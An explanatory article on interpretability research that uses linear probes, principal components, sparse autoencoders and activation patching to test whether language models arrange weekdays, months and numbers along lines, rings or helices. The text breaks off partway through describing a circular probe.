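# Testing for order and circles in neural network activations: linear probes and feature directions

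## Lines, circles and clusters in a network's activations

A neural network turns every input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and the activations for related inputs often form a recognisable shape. In several language models, the activations for the days of the week lie around a circle in calendar order. Those for the numbers 0 to 99 lie along something like a line with a periodic twist. Interpretability researchers, who study what networks learn and how they compute, test for such shapes by fitting linear maps to the activations, breaking them into simpler parts, or editing them while the network runs. The results support claims ranging from the weaker one that a program can recover the weekday from the activations to the stronger one that the network does its calendar arithmetic by moving around the circle.

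### What a network holds while it runs

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, the network holds a vector of numbers called the activation.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe these activations as a running total at each token position, the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream through a linear map, computes something, and adds its result back. For layer ℓ this gives

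h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ),

where a(ℓ) comes from the attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another, and m(ℓ) comes from the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at a single position. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Information added to the residual stream stays there until a later layer removes it, so a researcher can look for the weekday at many depths. The stream's individual coordinates have no special meaning, because rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, leaves the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore usually look for directions and planes rather than single coordinates. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that coordinates are meaningful units inside an MLP, because a nonlinear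 function acts on each one separately.

### Averages, probes, dictionaries and edits

A single activation at the word "Tuesday" reflects much besides the day, such as the sentence's grammar and topic. Averaging over many sentences removes much of this. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) put each of the seven days into twenty sentence templates such as "On Tuesday, she missed her train" and averaged the activations for each day to get seven weekday centroids. A centroid can mislead, because if half the activations sit in one clump and half in another, it falls in the empty space between them.

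Centroids still have thousands of coordinates, too many to plot directly. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. Plotting two or three of these components often makes a shape visible. PCA doesn't receive the labels, so it can't use them to arrange the points in calendar order. But it ranks directions by variance, and the directions with the most variance may not show the structure being studied. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports that the clearest circles for days and months were mostly in the second and third components, because the first tracked how strongly the concept was present.

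The result also depends on the choice of inputs. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) ran PCA on activations from GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. For the numbers 0 to 99, the first component rose almost in a straight line. For the numbers 0 to 360, it broke sharply at 100, apparently because the model represents three-digit numbers differently.

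A linear probe does receive the labels. The researcher freezes the network, collects activations h with known labels y, and fits weights w and a constant b so that the prediction ŷ = w·h + b comes close to y. For a numerical label the usual score is R², the share of the label's variance that the probe predicts:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where ȳ is the mean label. A perfect fit scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0. On inputs that the probe never saw in fitting, the score can fall below 0.

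The weights w define a direction in activation space. More generally, a feature direction φ is a single direction assumed to represent one concept. If that assumption holds, the projection φ·h measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of φ to the activation should push the model's behaviour toward the concept.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) look for such directions without labels. An SAE learns a large dictionary D of directions and approximates each activation as h ≈ Dz, where nearly all entries of z are zero. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the size of the entries in z. The dictionary usually has several times more directions than the activation has dimensions, on the theory, called superposition, that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions. Barez and colleagues still treat superposition as a hypothesis, since SAEs can recover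 interpretable directions even where it does not hold.

Unlike these methods, patching changes the network's activations while it runs. In the version that Kantamneni and Tegmark used, the model first runs on a "clean" sum a + b, and the researcher stores the activation at the token for a. The model then runs on a "corrupted" sum a′ + b, and the researcher replaces the activation at a′ with the stored one. If the score for the clean answer rises, the stored activation carried something that the model uses to add. To test for a particular shape, the researcher can insert only part of an activation, or a synthetic version built from a fitted curve.

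### Five arrangements

Seven evenly spaced centroids, one for each day of the week, could lie on a straight line, with each day one step further in the same direction. They could also lie on a curved arc, still in order, with Monday and Sunday at the two open ends. In a ring the ends meet, so Sunday is as close to Monday as Tuesday is. In a simplex every day is equally far from every other, so the geometry contains no order. The distances below are for perfect versions of each shape, with the distance from Monday to Tuesday set to 1 and a half circle as the arc.

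| Arrangement | Dimensions needed | Monday to Thursday | Monday to Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Arc (half circle) | 2 | 2.73 | 3.86 |
| Ring | 2 | 2.25 | 1 |
| Simplex | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Real activations fall between these ideals. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, Gupta and colleagues measured gaps of 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring weekdays, whereas the gaps in an evenly spaced ring would be about 51 degrees. The difference between an arc and a ring is also a matter of degree. *Context Is King* (2026) measures it with the ratio in the last column of the table, which is the distance from the last value to the first divided by the typical distance between neighbours. This ratio is near 1 for a closed ring and much larger for an open arc.

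Numbers supply the examples of the other shapes. Engels and colleagues mention an earlier finding of a U-shaped curve for the numbers between 0 and 100, which Hanna and colleagues saw only in one kind of prompt and which turned out to have no causal role. The helix combines a line with one or more circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the activation for a number a as a linear map applied to the list

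a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …

with one cosine and one sine for each period T. They settled on the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The linear term places 47 between 46 and 48. The circle of period 10 brings 47 near 7 and 97, which share its last digit, and the period of 2 separates odd from even. With four periods the list has nine entries, so the "helix" is a good deal more complicated than a corkscrew in three dimensions.

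Engels and colleagues illustrate the simplex with dog breeds. A network could give each breed its own direction, with only one active at a time, and no breed would come "next" after another. Weekdays could in principle work the same way, because a model that has merely memorised them as seven unrelated words need not arrange them in calendar order.

### The linear representation hypothesis, and what "linear" means in it

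Much of this toolkit relies on the linear representation hypothesis, best known in the wording that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace that wording to a 2022 paper on toy models of superposition. They counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

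The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis is that all features are directions, and the weak version is that some are. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always accept a counterexample as one of the features that aren't directions. Lee and colleagues and Barez and colleagues both list the weekday circles as evidence against the strong version.

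A single direction cannot represent the days of the week arranged in a ring. Projecting every day onto a line through the ring's centre and Monday puts Tuesday on the same point as Sunday, and Wednesday on the same point as Saturday. Rotating the line separates these pairs but interleaves the days, and no line puts them in order from Monday to Sunday. Two directions are enough, one for the cosine of each day's angle and one for the sine, and a linear probe with two outputs can read both. Since linear tools can easily recover the plane containing the ring, it is debatable whether the ring counts as a non-linear representation.

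Chris Olah, a co-author of the 2022 paper, conceded in an informal note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the original definition had conflated two claims. The first is that features are one-dimensional. The second is that they are linear in the mathematical sense, meaning that the vectors of two features add when both are present, and a feature's vector gets longer when the feature is more intense. Olah considers the second claim much deeper. If some features turn out to have several dimensions, most existing methods still work with small changes, but if addition and scaling fail, researchers have to rethink even how to read a network's weights.

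A ring can satisfy both of Olah's conditions. Each point on it defines a ray from a zero point, where the angle gives the day and the length gives the intensity. The first principal component that Engels and colleagues found fits this rather well, since it corresponds to the radius of the circle, and they suggest thinking of the whole structure as a cone. In a footnote, they also accept that their circles are "linear" in that they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and "non-linear" only in that this subspace has more than one dimension. "Multi-dimensional" is a less confusing term than "non-linear" for this second property.

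Researchers also disagree about whether the ring is a single two-dimensional feature or several one-dimensional features arranged in a circle. Engels and colleagues propose a statistical criterion, under which a two-dimensional feature is reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that are independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or never active together, as with dog breeds. Points spread around a circle cannot be split in either way, because their cosine and sine constrain each other. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) argues that circular structure is compatible with one-dimensional features so long as those features can rebuild it, and offers twelve month-related SAE features as an example. Olah's note says that any multi-dimensional feature can probably be described as a collection of one-dimensional ones, but that continuity would favour the multi-dimensional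 description, for instance if "midnight on Tuesday" had a place between Tuesday and Wednesday.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that there is still no consensus on the wording, and adds a complication for Olah's preferred reading. Some directions seem to encode a coordinate, such as the cosine of an angle. Doubling an intensity gives more of the same thing, but doubling a coordinate gives a different value or an impossible one. A ring of centroids therefore rules out a single direction carrying the whole calendar order, but leaves open what the network's basic units are.

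### Four claims about an ordered set

Lee and colleagues complain that papers on the hypothesis often confuse whether a representation forms with whether the network uses it. Claims about ordered and cyclic sets need a finer division into four, each stronger than the one before.

1. *The order is readable.* A linear map can recover each value's place in the order from the activation. The test is a linear probe, scored on inputs that it never saw and compared with suitable controls.
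2. *The activations lie in that order.* Values that are neighbours in the calendar or on the number line are also neighbours in activation space. The test compares the distances between centroids with those that a line, an arc, a ring or a simplex would produce.
3. *The model computes with the arrangement.* Moving an activation to another place in the arrangement changes the output to match. The test is patching.
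4. *Intermediate positions carry meaning.* A point halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday stands for something halfway between them. The test looks for natural inputs whose activations land there, and checks whether placing an activation there produces an intermediate output.

A high probe score does not show that the activations lie in order. If the centroids for the seven days of the week form a simplex, they have no order, yet a linear map can send them to any seven targets, including the numbers 1 to 7 in calendar order or any scrambled order. If the centroids form a perfect ring instead of a line, a linear probe for the day's number from 1 to 7 still reaches an R² of about 0.66.

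A model can also have an orderly arrangement in its activations without using it for the computation one would expect. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as which month comes six months after August. The months lie on a circle in the activations at the month's token, but the model answers by ordinary addition. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February.

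A researcher who has seven centroids and wants a curve must draw the parts in between, which may not mean anything. Gupta and colleagues call the assumption that they do the continuous manifold assumption. A representation manifold is a curve or surface along which a concept's value is said to vary. They require evidence both that activations occur naturally in the parts between centroids and that the rest of the network responds to them as intermediate values. For the weekday ring in Llama-3.1-8B, they found seven separate states with little in between, but Engels and colleagues had earlier seen phrases like "very late on Monday" shift toward the following day in Mistral 7B, another open-weight model.

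All four claims also need to specify what they apply to. Lee and colleagues argue that a statement about linear representation is testable only if it specifies the model, the place in the network, the feature and the set of inputs. The month and weekday questions show how much the place alone can matter. Feucht and colleagues recovered the circle for the starting month or day at its own token across the layers. At the final token, where the model produces its answer, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, even though the answer had begun to emerge by layer 18.

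## Testing for order and magnitude with a straight-line fit

The usual first test for order is to fit a linear probe to the values themselves, such as years, latitudes or the sizes of numbers. A high score supports only the first of the four claims, that the order is readable, and even that support depends on choices about the data, the fit and the scoring.

### Fitting and scoring the probe

To test whether a model represents how large a number is, a researcher stores one activation h for each number in many texts, at one layer and one token. The target y is either the number or its logarithm, and the probe's weights w and constant b are the ones that minimise

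Σ (y − w·h − b)² + λ‖w‖².

The first term is the squared prediction error and the second penalises large weights, so this method is ridge regression. Activations have thousands of coordinates, often more than there are examples, so without the penalty many weight vectors would fit the training data perfectly. The penalty favours directions along which the values are widely spread, because small weights are enough to predict them.

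The choice of token matters because these models process text from left to right. If a tokeniser splits 47 into 4 and 7, the activation at the 4 contains nothing about the 7, so most studies use the last token of a number or name. A later token can work even better. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) probed newspaper headlines for their publication dates and got a better score from a full stop after the headline than from its last word. Putting ten random tokens in front of a name made the score noticeably worse.

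The fit also depends on the layer. Gurnee and Tegmark's scores rose through the first half of the network and then levelled off. Researchers who try every layer and report the best test score will overstate the fit, so they should choose the layer using separate validation data.

Taking the logarithm changes how much each error counts. The largest numbers dominate a fit to raw values, but on a log scale, mistaking 10 for 20 is as large an error as mistaking 1,000 for 2,000. The choice also changes what a good fit shows. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) fitted their probes to log₂ of the number in all their experiments, for numerical stability. Their good fits are therefore evidence that the logarithm is linearly readable, which is different from the value named in the title.

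Most studies score the probe with R², and many add Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the predictions with the order of the true values and ignores the spacing between values. If a model placed the numbers 1 to 1,000 along a line at positions equal to their logarithms, a straight-line fit to the raw numbers would have a perfect rank correlation but an R² of about 0.76.

The last choice is what to hold out. If the test set contains new sentences with the same numbers, a probe can succeed by learning a separate output for each number. Holding out every sentence that contains a given number prevents this. For example, if seven weekday centroids form a simplex, a probe fitted on six of them predicts the average of those six values for the seventh. Repeating this for every day gives an R² of −0.36.

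### Places and dates in Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark popularized this kind of probe for continuous quantities. They assembled six datasets of about 20,000 to 40,000 entries each: places in the world, in the United States and in New York City; historical figures with their death years; songs, films and books with their release dates; and *New York Times* headlines. They ran the entries through Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta, and fitted ridge probes to predict latitude and longitude or the date.

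For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the linear probe's test R² was 0.91 for world places, 0.86 for American places, 0.84 for death years, 0.89 for release dates and 0.75 for headlines. It was only 0.36 for places in New York City, many of which were obscure schools and bridges. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised these scores by at most 0.015 and lowered some of them, so the nonlinear probe found little that the linear one had missed.

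They also raised the main objection to their own result. Suppose the model represents only which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. A latitude probe could then give each country's direction a weight equal to that country's latitude, and it would predict the latitude of central France for every French town. The probe would score highly, but all its information about where countries are would have come from the labels used to fit it.

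To test this, they left out one country at a time, fitted the probe on the rest and looked at where it put the missing country's places. They measured the error for each place as the fraction of other places whose predictions fell closer to its true location than its own prediction did. Random guessing scores 0.5 on this measure.

| Dataset (Llama-2-70B) | Block left out | Error with the block in training | Error with the block left out |
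|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

In this test, the probe remained almost as accurate for dates but became less accurate for places. It put the missing countries in roughly the right direction from the centre of the map but at the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model has its own spatial coordinates, which the probe converts into degrees. The results are evidence against the model having only country labels, but they acknowledged that it could still have broader, overlapping labels such as "Mediterranean" or "around 1700", which would let the probe use examples outside a missing block to make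 predictions inside it.

Training the probe without one type of entity, such as books, tests whether one direction works for all types. The error rose only from 0.113 to 0.147 for world places, but from 0.159 to 0.271 for entertainment. The rank correlation stayed high even for entertainment, so the probe had kept the books in order while shifting them all earlier or later.

A probe on thousands of coordinates can also memorise a lot, so they repeated the fit on a small number of principal components. As they added components, the rank correlation rose much faster than R², which makes sense if the order lies in a few prominent directions and the probe needs many more to match the exact scale of years or degrees.

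None of this shows that the model uses the direction. They took one step towards showing it by finding single neurons in Llama-2-7B whose weights resembled the probe's. When they fixed one such "time neuron" at various values, the model's predicted decade for a famous song, a film and a book changed. They used nine random neurons from the same layer as a comparison.

### Directions that change the answer

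Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, went further with interventions. They asked models questions, such as when Karl Popper was born, about six properties: birth year, death year, population, elevation, latitude and longitude. They trained probes to predict the model's own answer rather than the correct number, so the method doesn't require the model to answer accurately.

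They replaced ridge regression with partial least squares, which finds a few directions that vary together with the target. On 1,000 entities per property in Llama-2-13B, seven directions predicted birth years with an R² of 0.91. The other properties reached at least 0.79, except elevation at 0.43. Shuffled labels and random activations produced no comparable fit. Partial least squares needed between 2 and 17 directions, while probes on principal components needed 50 to 100, because the first principal components capture whatever varies most, whether or not it relates to the target.

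For the intervention, they added a multiple α of one of these directions to the activations around the entity's name, over five layers, and asked the question again. They varied α in 80 steps from strongly negative to strongly positive and computed the rank correlation between α and the model's answers. Along the fifth birth-year direction, the answer for Popper moved from 1880 through the correct 1902 to 2012, with a correlation of 0.98. The first direction predicted birth years best but controlled the answers less well. With negative α, the answer fell to 1619, rose to 1888 and fell again to 1815.

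Properties with better probe scores also did not always give better control over the answer. Elevation had a far worse probe score than birth year, but edits to elevation had a slightly higher correlation with the answer (0.88 versus 0.84, averaged over 100 new entities).

The answers changed in the right order but in very uneven steps, so the word "monotonic" in the paper's title is accurate. For the German town of Zittau, a small push along the population direction changed the answer from 40,000 to 10 million, and a larger one changed it to 7.5 billion. The model apparently jumped between numbers that are common in text, such as the populations of China and the Earth.

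The edits were not very specific either. Pushing along the birth-year direction also moved the model's answers about death years, with a correlation of 0.68. Some of this effect is expected, because people born later tend to die later. But across all the properties, Llama-2-7B had an average correlation of 0.65 for the intended property and 0.53 for the others, which suggests that the edits partly shifted a general representation of numerical size. The gap was wider in Llama-2-13B, where the averages were 0.85 and 0.58.

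### The size of a numeral

Numbers written in the text give a cleaner test than birth years, because the model doesn't have to recall a fact. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) studies questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² is larger than 580. For each layer of seven open models with seven or eight billion parameters, they fitted a ridge probe to predict log₂ of each number from the activation at the numeral's last token. They chose the layer on validation data and scored its probe on a third set.

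In Mistral-7B, the probe reached an R² above 0.998 on synthetic questions that mixed ordinary and scientific notation, with a median error of about 2.3%. On numerals from arXiv papers, R² fell to 0.51 and the median error rose to 19%. Both arXiv figures could result from most predictions being fairly close and a minority being far off, since R² depends on squared errors and the median isn't affected by the size of the largest ones. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers have many roles in scientific text and that the model may represent them in different subspaces, which a single probe could not capture.

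The synthetic score is less impressive than it looks because the numbers were spread evenly across lengths from two to nine digits, so nearly all the variation in their logarithms came from length. Predictions from the digit count alone would reach an R² of about 0.98. The small median error shows that the probe also picked up the leading digits, but this adds little to R².

The other reason, reported in a footnote, is that the probes transferred poorly between notations. A probe fitted only on ordinary decimals scored 0.56 on scientific notation, and one fitted only on scientific notation scored 0.34 on decimals. Each probe should have worked on the other notation if the model represented the size of a number on one common scale and both probes had found that scale. Fitting on both notations together finds a direction that works for both, but that direction could combine two partly separate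 codes. Yuchi and colleagues describe the synthetic probes as overfitted to very specific prompt formats.

They also fitted classifiers to activations at the end of the question to predict which number was larger. These were right at least 93% of the time in every model. The models' own answers, given after one worked example, were right only 50 to 70% of the time, and Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B nearly always named the second number. The same models made no mistakes when both numbers had the same notation. Models tended to answer more accurately when probes worked better in their first three layers, which fits the idea that size information appearing late in the network comes too late to use.

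Training offered some support for a causal link between the representation and the answer. Fine-tuning on the comparison task brought average accuracy to 91.6%, and adding the classifier's error to the training objective brought it to 94.8%, although one of the seven models got slightly worse. Training changes both the representation and the answer, so this is weaker evidence than editing the representation and measuring the effect on the answer.

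Models that read images have a similar gap. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs*, found that linear probes could rank photographs by age group with a correlation of up to 0.938. On four such tasks, the models' own digit answers were 16 to 77 percentage points less accurate than the probes.

### Distances follow the logarithm

Distances between centroids reflect every direction in the activations, whereas a probe finds only one useful direction. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, used these distances to test whether models space numbers evenly or logarithmically. Under Weber's law of human perception, the smallest difference people notice grows in proportion to the quantity, so 100 and 110 are about as hard to tell apart as 10 and 11. Logarithmic spacing would produce this pattern.

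Cacioli put 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 into five sentences each and averaged the activations for each number, which gave 325 pairwise distances. He then compared how well these distances followed the difference between the numbers, |a − b|, and the difference between their logarithms, |log a − log b|. In Llama-3-8B, at the layers with the strongest pattern, the logarithmic difference explained 83 to 88% of the variance, while the plain difference explained 14 to 32%. The logarithmic difference also fit better at all 16 later layers in both Llama and Mistral, and for durations and lengths as well as numbers.

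Larger numbers also have more digits, so he estimated how much of the variance in the distances each factor explained after controlling for the other. Log-magnitude explained 55 to 63% and digit count 8 to 15%. Many smooth curves that flatten out would produce similar distances, so the result supports compression in general more than the logarithm in particular. Also, nearly every number above 10 in the set was a multiple of ten, which would hide a circle for the last digit, one of the periodic number features that Kantamneni and Tegmark found.

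Cacioli presents this as the resolution of a dispute in which Zhu and colleagues had found linear encoding and other researchers logarithmic encoding. Part of the dispute disappears once one notices that Zhu and colleagues had fitted the logarithm all along. But distances and probes really can disagree, and it's easy to construct a case. Let a model represent each number x by

h(x) = (10 ln x)·u + (x/1000)·v,

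where u and v are directions at right angles. The distance between any two numbers up to 1,000 depends almost entirely on the difference in their logarithms. For 900 and 1,000, the first term contributes 1.05 and the second only 0.1. Yet a probe along v recovers the raw number exactly. The global geometry is logarithmic and the raw value is linearly readable, and neither finding refutes the other.

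Whether a probe would find v in practice depends on noise and the ridge penalty, because reading a faint component takes large weights. A narrow range of numbers makes disagreement even more likely, since a logarithmic curve is nearly straight between, say, 500 and 550. Cacioli relies on this second explanation.

The study's own probe had a different problem. With 26 centroids in 4,096 dimensions, a linear map can fit any labels, so the probe's R² of 1.0 at every layer gives no information about the model. Cacioli therefore had to check the direction another way, by confirming that the first principal component also correlated with log-magnitude.

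He then shifted activations along the probe's direction while the model compared quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". At layer 5 of Llama-3-8B, the shift changed the answer probabilities by only 2.8 percentage points, but this was about four times the effect of shifting in random directions. At layer 23, where the distances were closest to logarithmic, it had little more effect than a random shift. The model may compare numbers early and use the later arrangement for some other purpose. Or later layers may use size in a way that one straight direction doesn't capture.

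### What else changes with the number

Several properties of the input, including digit length, rise or fall with magnitude and can be mistaken for it. The cleanest way to remove the effect of digit length is to fit and score the probe on numbers of a single length, such as 100 to 999. Cacioli instead treated digit count as a second predictor, which uses all the data but depends on modelling its effect correctly.

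Neighbouring numbers also tend to look alike. For example, 47 and 48 share a digit, and Cacioli cites earlier work in which models' number representations mixed numerical distance with edit distance, the count of characters that differ. A matched set of numbers can separate the two distances. For instance, 199 and 200 are neighbours that differ in every digit, while 199 and 799 are 600 apart but differ in only one. Changing the notation also separates them, because 570 and 5.7 × 10² are equal in size but written differently. The poor transfer between notations in Yuchi and colleagues' footnote is therefore informative. Number words such as "forty-seven" would be another good test, which Cacioli planned but left for later work.

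Frequency is harder to separate from size. In a web corpus, Cacioli found that the number of mentions of an integer n fell roughly as n^−0.77. Taking logarithms gives

log frequency ≈ constant − 0.77 log n,

so any direction that tracked how common a number is would look like a direction for log-magnitude. His control was a set of 26 nouns matched to the numbers in frequency. The distances between the nouns followed their meanings, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.66, and hardly followed their frequencies, with correlations of 0.04 to 0.17. This makes frequency an unlikely source of the pattern, though nouns may simply differ from numbers here. A more direct check would use numbers whose frequency and size part ways, such as 100 and 97.

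A probe can also memorise the values of individual tokens. If the token "47" appears in both the training and test sets, the probe can score well on it this way. Holding out every occurrence of 47 removes this shortcut, unless the tokeniser splits 47 into digits that also appear in the training numbers. Comparing models with different tokenisers helps with that case. Llama-3 gives almost all of Cacioli's 26 numbers their own token, while Mistral splits every one of them, and the logarithmic pattern appeared in both models. Gurnee and Tegmark put all of an artist's songs on the same side of the train-test split for the same reason.

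### Brackets, tables and indentation

Token identity is a serious problem in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026). An earlier study had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's representations of character counts lie along a curve, and Bassi and Tomar looked for similar curves in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. Their four tasks involved the nesting depth of brackets, the indentation of Python code, the row and column of a table cell, and the order of magnitude of numbers in web text. The table gives the best test score over all layers. The score is accuracy except in the last row.

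| Task | Levels | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table column | 9 | 0.983 | 0.996 | 0.992 |
| Indentation | 6 | 0.943 | 0.947 | 0.944 |
| Table row | 15 | 0.746 | 0.821 | 0.803 |
| Bracket depth | 11 | 0.538 | 0.525 | 0.573 |
| Order of magnitude (R²) | 9 | 0.536 | 0.549 | 0.688 |

All the accuracies come from logistic regression, which learns a separate set of weights for each level and treats the levels as unordered categories. It would do just as well if the levels formed a simplex, so high accuracy is no evidence that column 4 lies between columns 3 and 5. Bassi and Tomar relied on PCA of the centroids for evidence of order.

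The probe for bracket depth reached at least 99% accuracy on its training data but only 53 to 57% on test data. Chance is about 9%, so the probe had learned something, but the researchers suspect that much of what it learned was a link between depth and particular bracket characters that didn't hold in new text. They still list bracket depth as one of the clearest one-dimensional arrangements, because the first principal component explained more than 90% of the variance between centroids.

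That figure may show only that one depth is unlike the others. Bassi and Tomar describe their result as a one-dimensional manifold with an outlier at depth 0, and they report that in Gemma-2-2B the centroid for depth 0 points in a distinct direction while those for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical. An outlier and a tight cluster are enough to produce such a figure. Suppose ten centroids are scattered at random, each one unit from their common centre, and an eleventh is ten units from it. The first component then runs from the outlier to the cluster and explains at least 90% of the variance, even though the ten have no order.

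Depths 1 to 10 could still have a faint order. Their centroids may share a large common part that makes them look alike despite small, regular differences, and a few sparse autoencoder features in the Gemma models rose steadily with depth. Repeating the PCA without depth 0 and computing the rank correlation between its first component and depth would show whether these depths are ordered. Until then, the bracket result is better evidence for a distinction between inside and outside brackets than for a scale of depth. The evidence for a scale is stronger for table columns, which have both a dominant first component and almost perfect test accuracy.

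Numbers gave the worst results. Bassi and Tomar used ridge regression to predict order of magnitude, and in Gemma-2-9B the best test R² came from layer 0, before any attention. At one deeper layer the probe had a training R² of 0.99 and a test R² of −2.92, a sign of severe overfitting. The centroids needed four or five components and showed no clear progression. Cacioli's logarithmic distances came from fixed sentences, whereas numbers in ordinary web text can be dates, prices, scores and much else. The poor result therefore resembles the drop that Yuchi and colleagues saw on arXiv papers.

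Bassi and Tomar contrast this failure with Heinzerling and Inui's success, which they attribute to encoder models (models that read a whole text at once). But Heinzerling and Inui used Llama 2, which reads text from left to right, as Gemma and Qwen do. A more likely reason for their success is that they fitted their directions to one property at a time, always in the same question.

### A line learned from neighbours

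All these models learned their orderings from ordinary text, where confounds are common. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, removed them by training a one-layer transformer on made-up tokens that had a hidden order but no digits or meaning. The training data contained only comparisons between immediate neighbours, such as A before B and B before C, and Singh tested the model on distant pairs such as A and F.

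The model learned to order the distant pairs, and as it learned, its embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens) moved onto a line. With 15 items, their positions along the first principal component correlated at 0.96 with the hidden rank. The model was also more confident about pairs that were further apart, as humans and other animals are in comparable experiments. The line decayed with further training, and the reported figures come from when accuracy on distant pairs peaked.

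Singh explains the line with a short optimisation argument. Let sᵢ be the position of item i along the direction that the model uses for comparisons. Training on neighbours requires sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ ≥ γ for some margin γ, and weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, favours the shortest embeddings that satisfy this. Any part of an embedding that points away from the comparison direction adds length without helping, so it vanishes. What remains is a single line with equal gaps,

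sᵢ = γ(i − (N − 1)/2),

for N items numbered from 0. Distant comparisons then come for free, because the gaps add up.

In the trained model, the gaps at the ends were wider than those in the middle. Singh attributes this to the end items having only one neighbour each, but the argument above already accounts for that and still gives equal gaps. The actual training loss is a better explanation, since it keeps falling as a gap grows beyond any fixed margin. Widening an end gap moves only one item outward, so it adds much less length than widening the middle gap, which moves half the items.

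Singh then looked for similar lines in Qwen2.5-1.5B, an ordinary language model, using the digits 0 to 9, the twelve months and a list of size words from "tiny" to "gigantic". The digits' positions on the second component had a correlation of about 0.81 with their rank. The first component mostly separated 0 from the other digits, much as an unusual value dominated it in the bracket problem. Probe directions for the three sets were nearly at right angles, so the model had no general direction for "further along in the order".

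The months fitted a line worst, with a correlation of 0.41. Singh takes this as a sign that the calendar is a cycle. That is plausible, since other studies have found circles for months, but the correlation alone can't establish it. If twelve months lie on a perfect ring, their positions along one axis can have any correlation with month number from 0 to 0.79, depending on the direction of the axis. A correlation of 0.41 is within that range, but months in a weak or jumbled order would also give a correlation in that range. The probe needs a second output to distinguish a ring from a poor line.

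## Testing for a cycle with circular and Fourier probes

A single direction can't represent the days of the week in cyclic order, because the seven steps along it from one Monday to the next must add up to zero. A straight-line fit to days arranged in a ring can still get a decent score.

### Fitting a straight line to a circle

Suppose the seven weekday centroids are evenly spaced on a perfect circle, and number the days from j = 0 for Monday to j = 6 for Sunday. In the plane of the circle, each centroid has the coordinates cos(2πj/7) and sin(2πj/7). The linear probe that best predicts j from them is

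ŷ = 3 − cos(2πj/7) − 2.08 sin(2πj/7).

| Day | True number | Predicted number |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 2.00 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 0.75 |
| Wednesday | 2 | 1.20 |
| Thursday | 3 | 3.00 |
| Friday | 4 | 4.80 |
| Saturday | 5 | 5.25 |
| Sunday | 6 | 4.00 |

This probe has an R² of 0.66 and a rank correlation of 0.79, so a researcher could easily take the ring for a noisy line. The errors give it away. They are worst where the week wraps round, with Monday predicted as Wednesday and Sunday as Friday, and these two days account for 85% of the squared error. For a cycle of n values, the same calculation gives

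R² = 6 / ((n² − 1) sin²(π/n)),

which is 0.63 for the twelve months and never falls below 0.61, however long the cycle.

A quick check is to start the numbering on another day. If the days lie on a ring, the score stays at 0.66 and the big errors move to the new starting point. If they lie on a straight line from Monday to Sunday, the score drops from 1 to 0.25 or less. Both checks assume that the probe is given only the plane or line being tested, because a probe given thousands of coordinates could fit any numbering.

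### The circular probe

Engels and colleagues used a probe with two outputs, whose targets were points on a circle. Their 49 prompts, such as "Two days from Monday is", covered every combination of seven days and seven durations. They took the activation h at the day's token. The procedure has four steps.

1. Run PCA on the activations and keep the top five components. If the rows of W are these five directions, each activation becomes a list of five numbers, Wh.
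2. Give each activation the target (cos(2πj/7), sin(2πj/7)), where j is the number of its day.
3. Fit the matrix P, with two rows and five columns, that minimises Σ ‖PWh − (cos(2πj/7), sin(2πj/7))‖² over all the activations.
4. For a new activation, compute the two outputs (x, y) = PWh.

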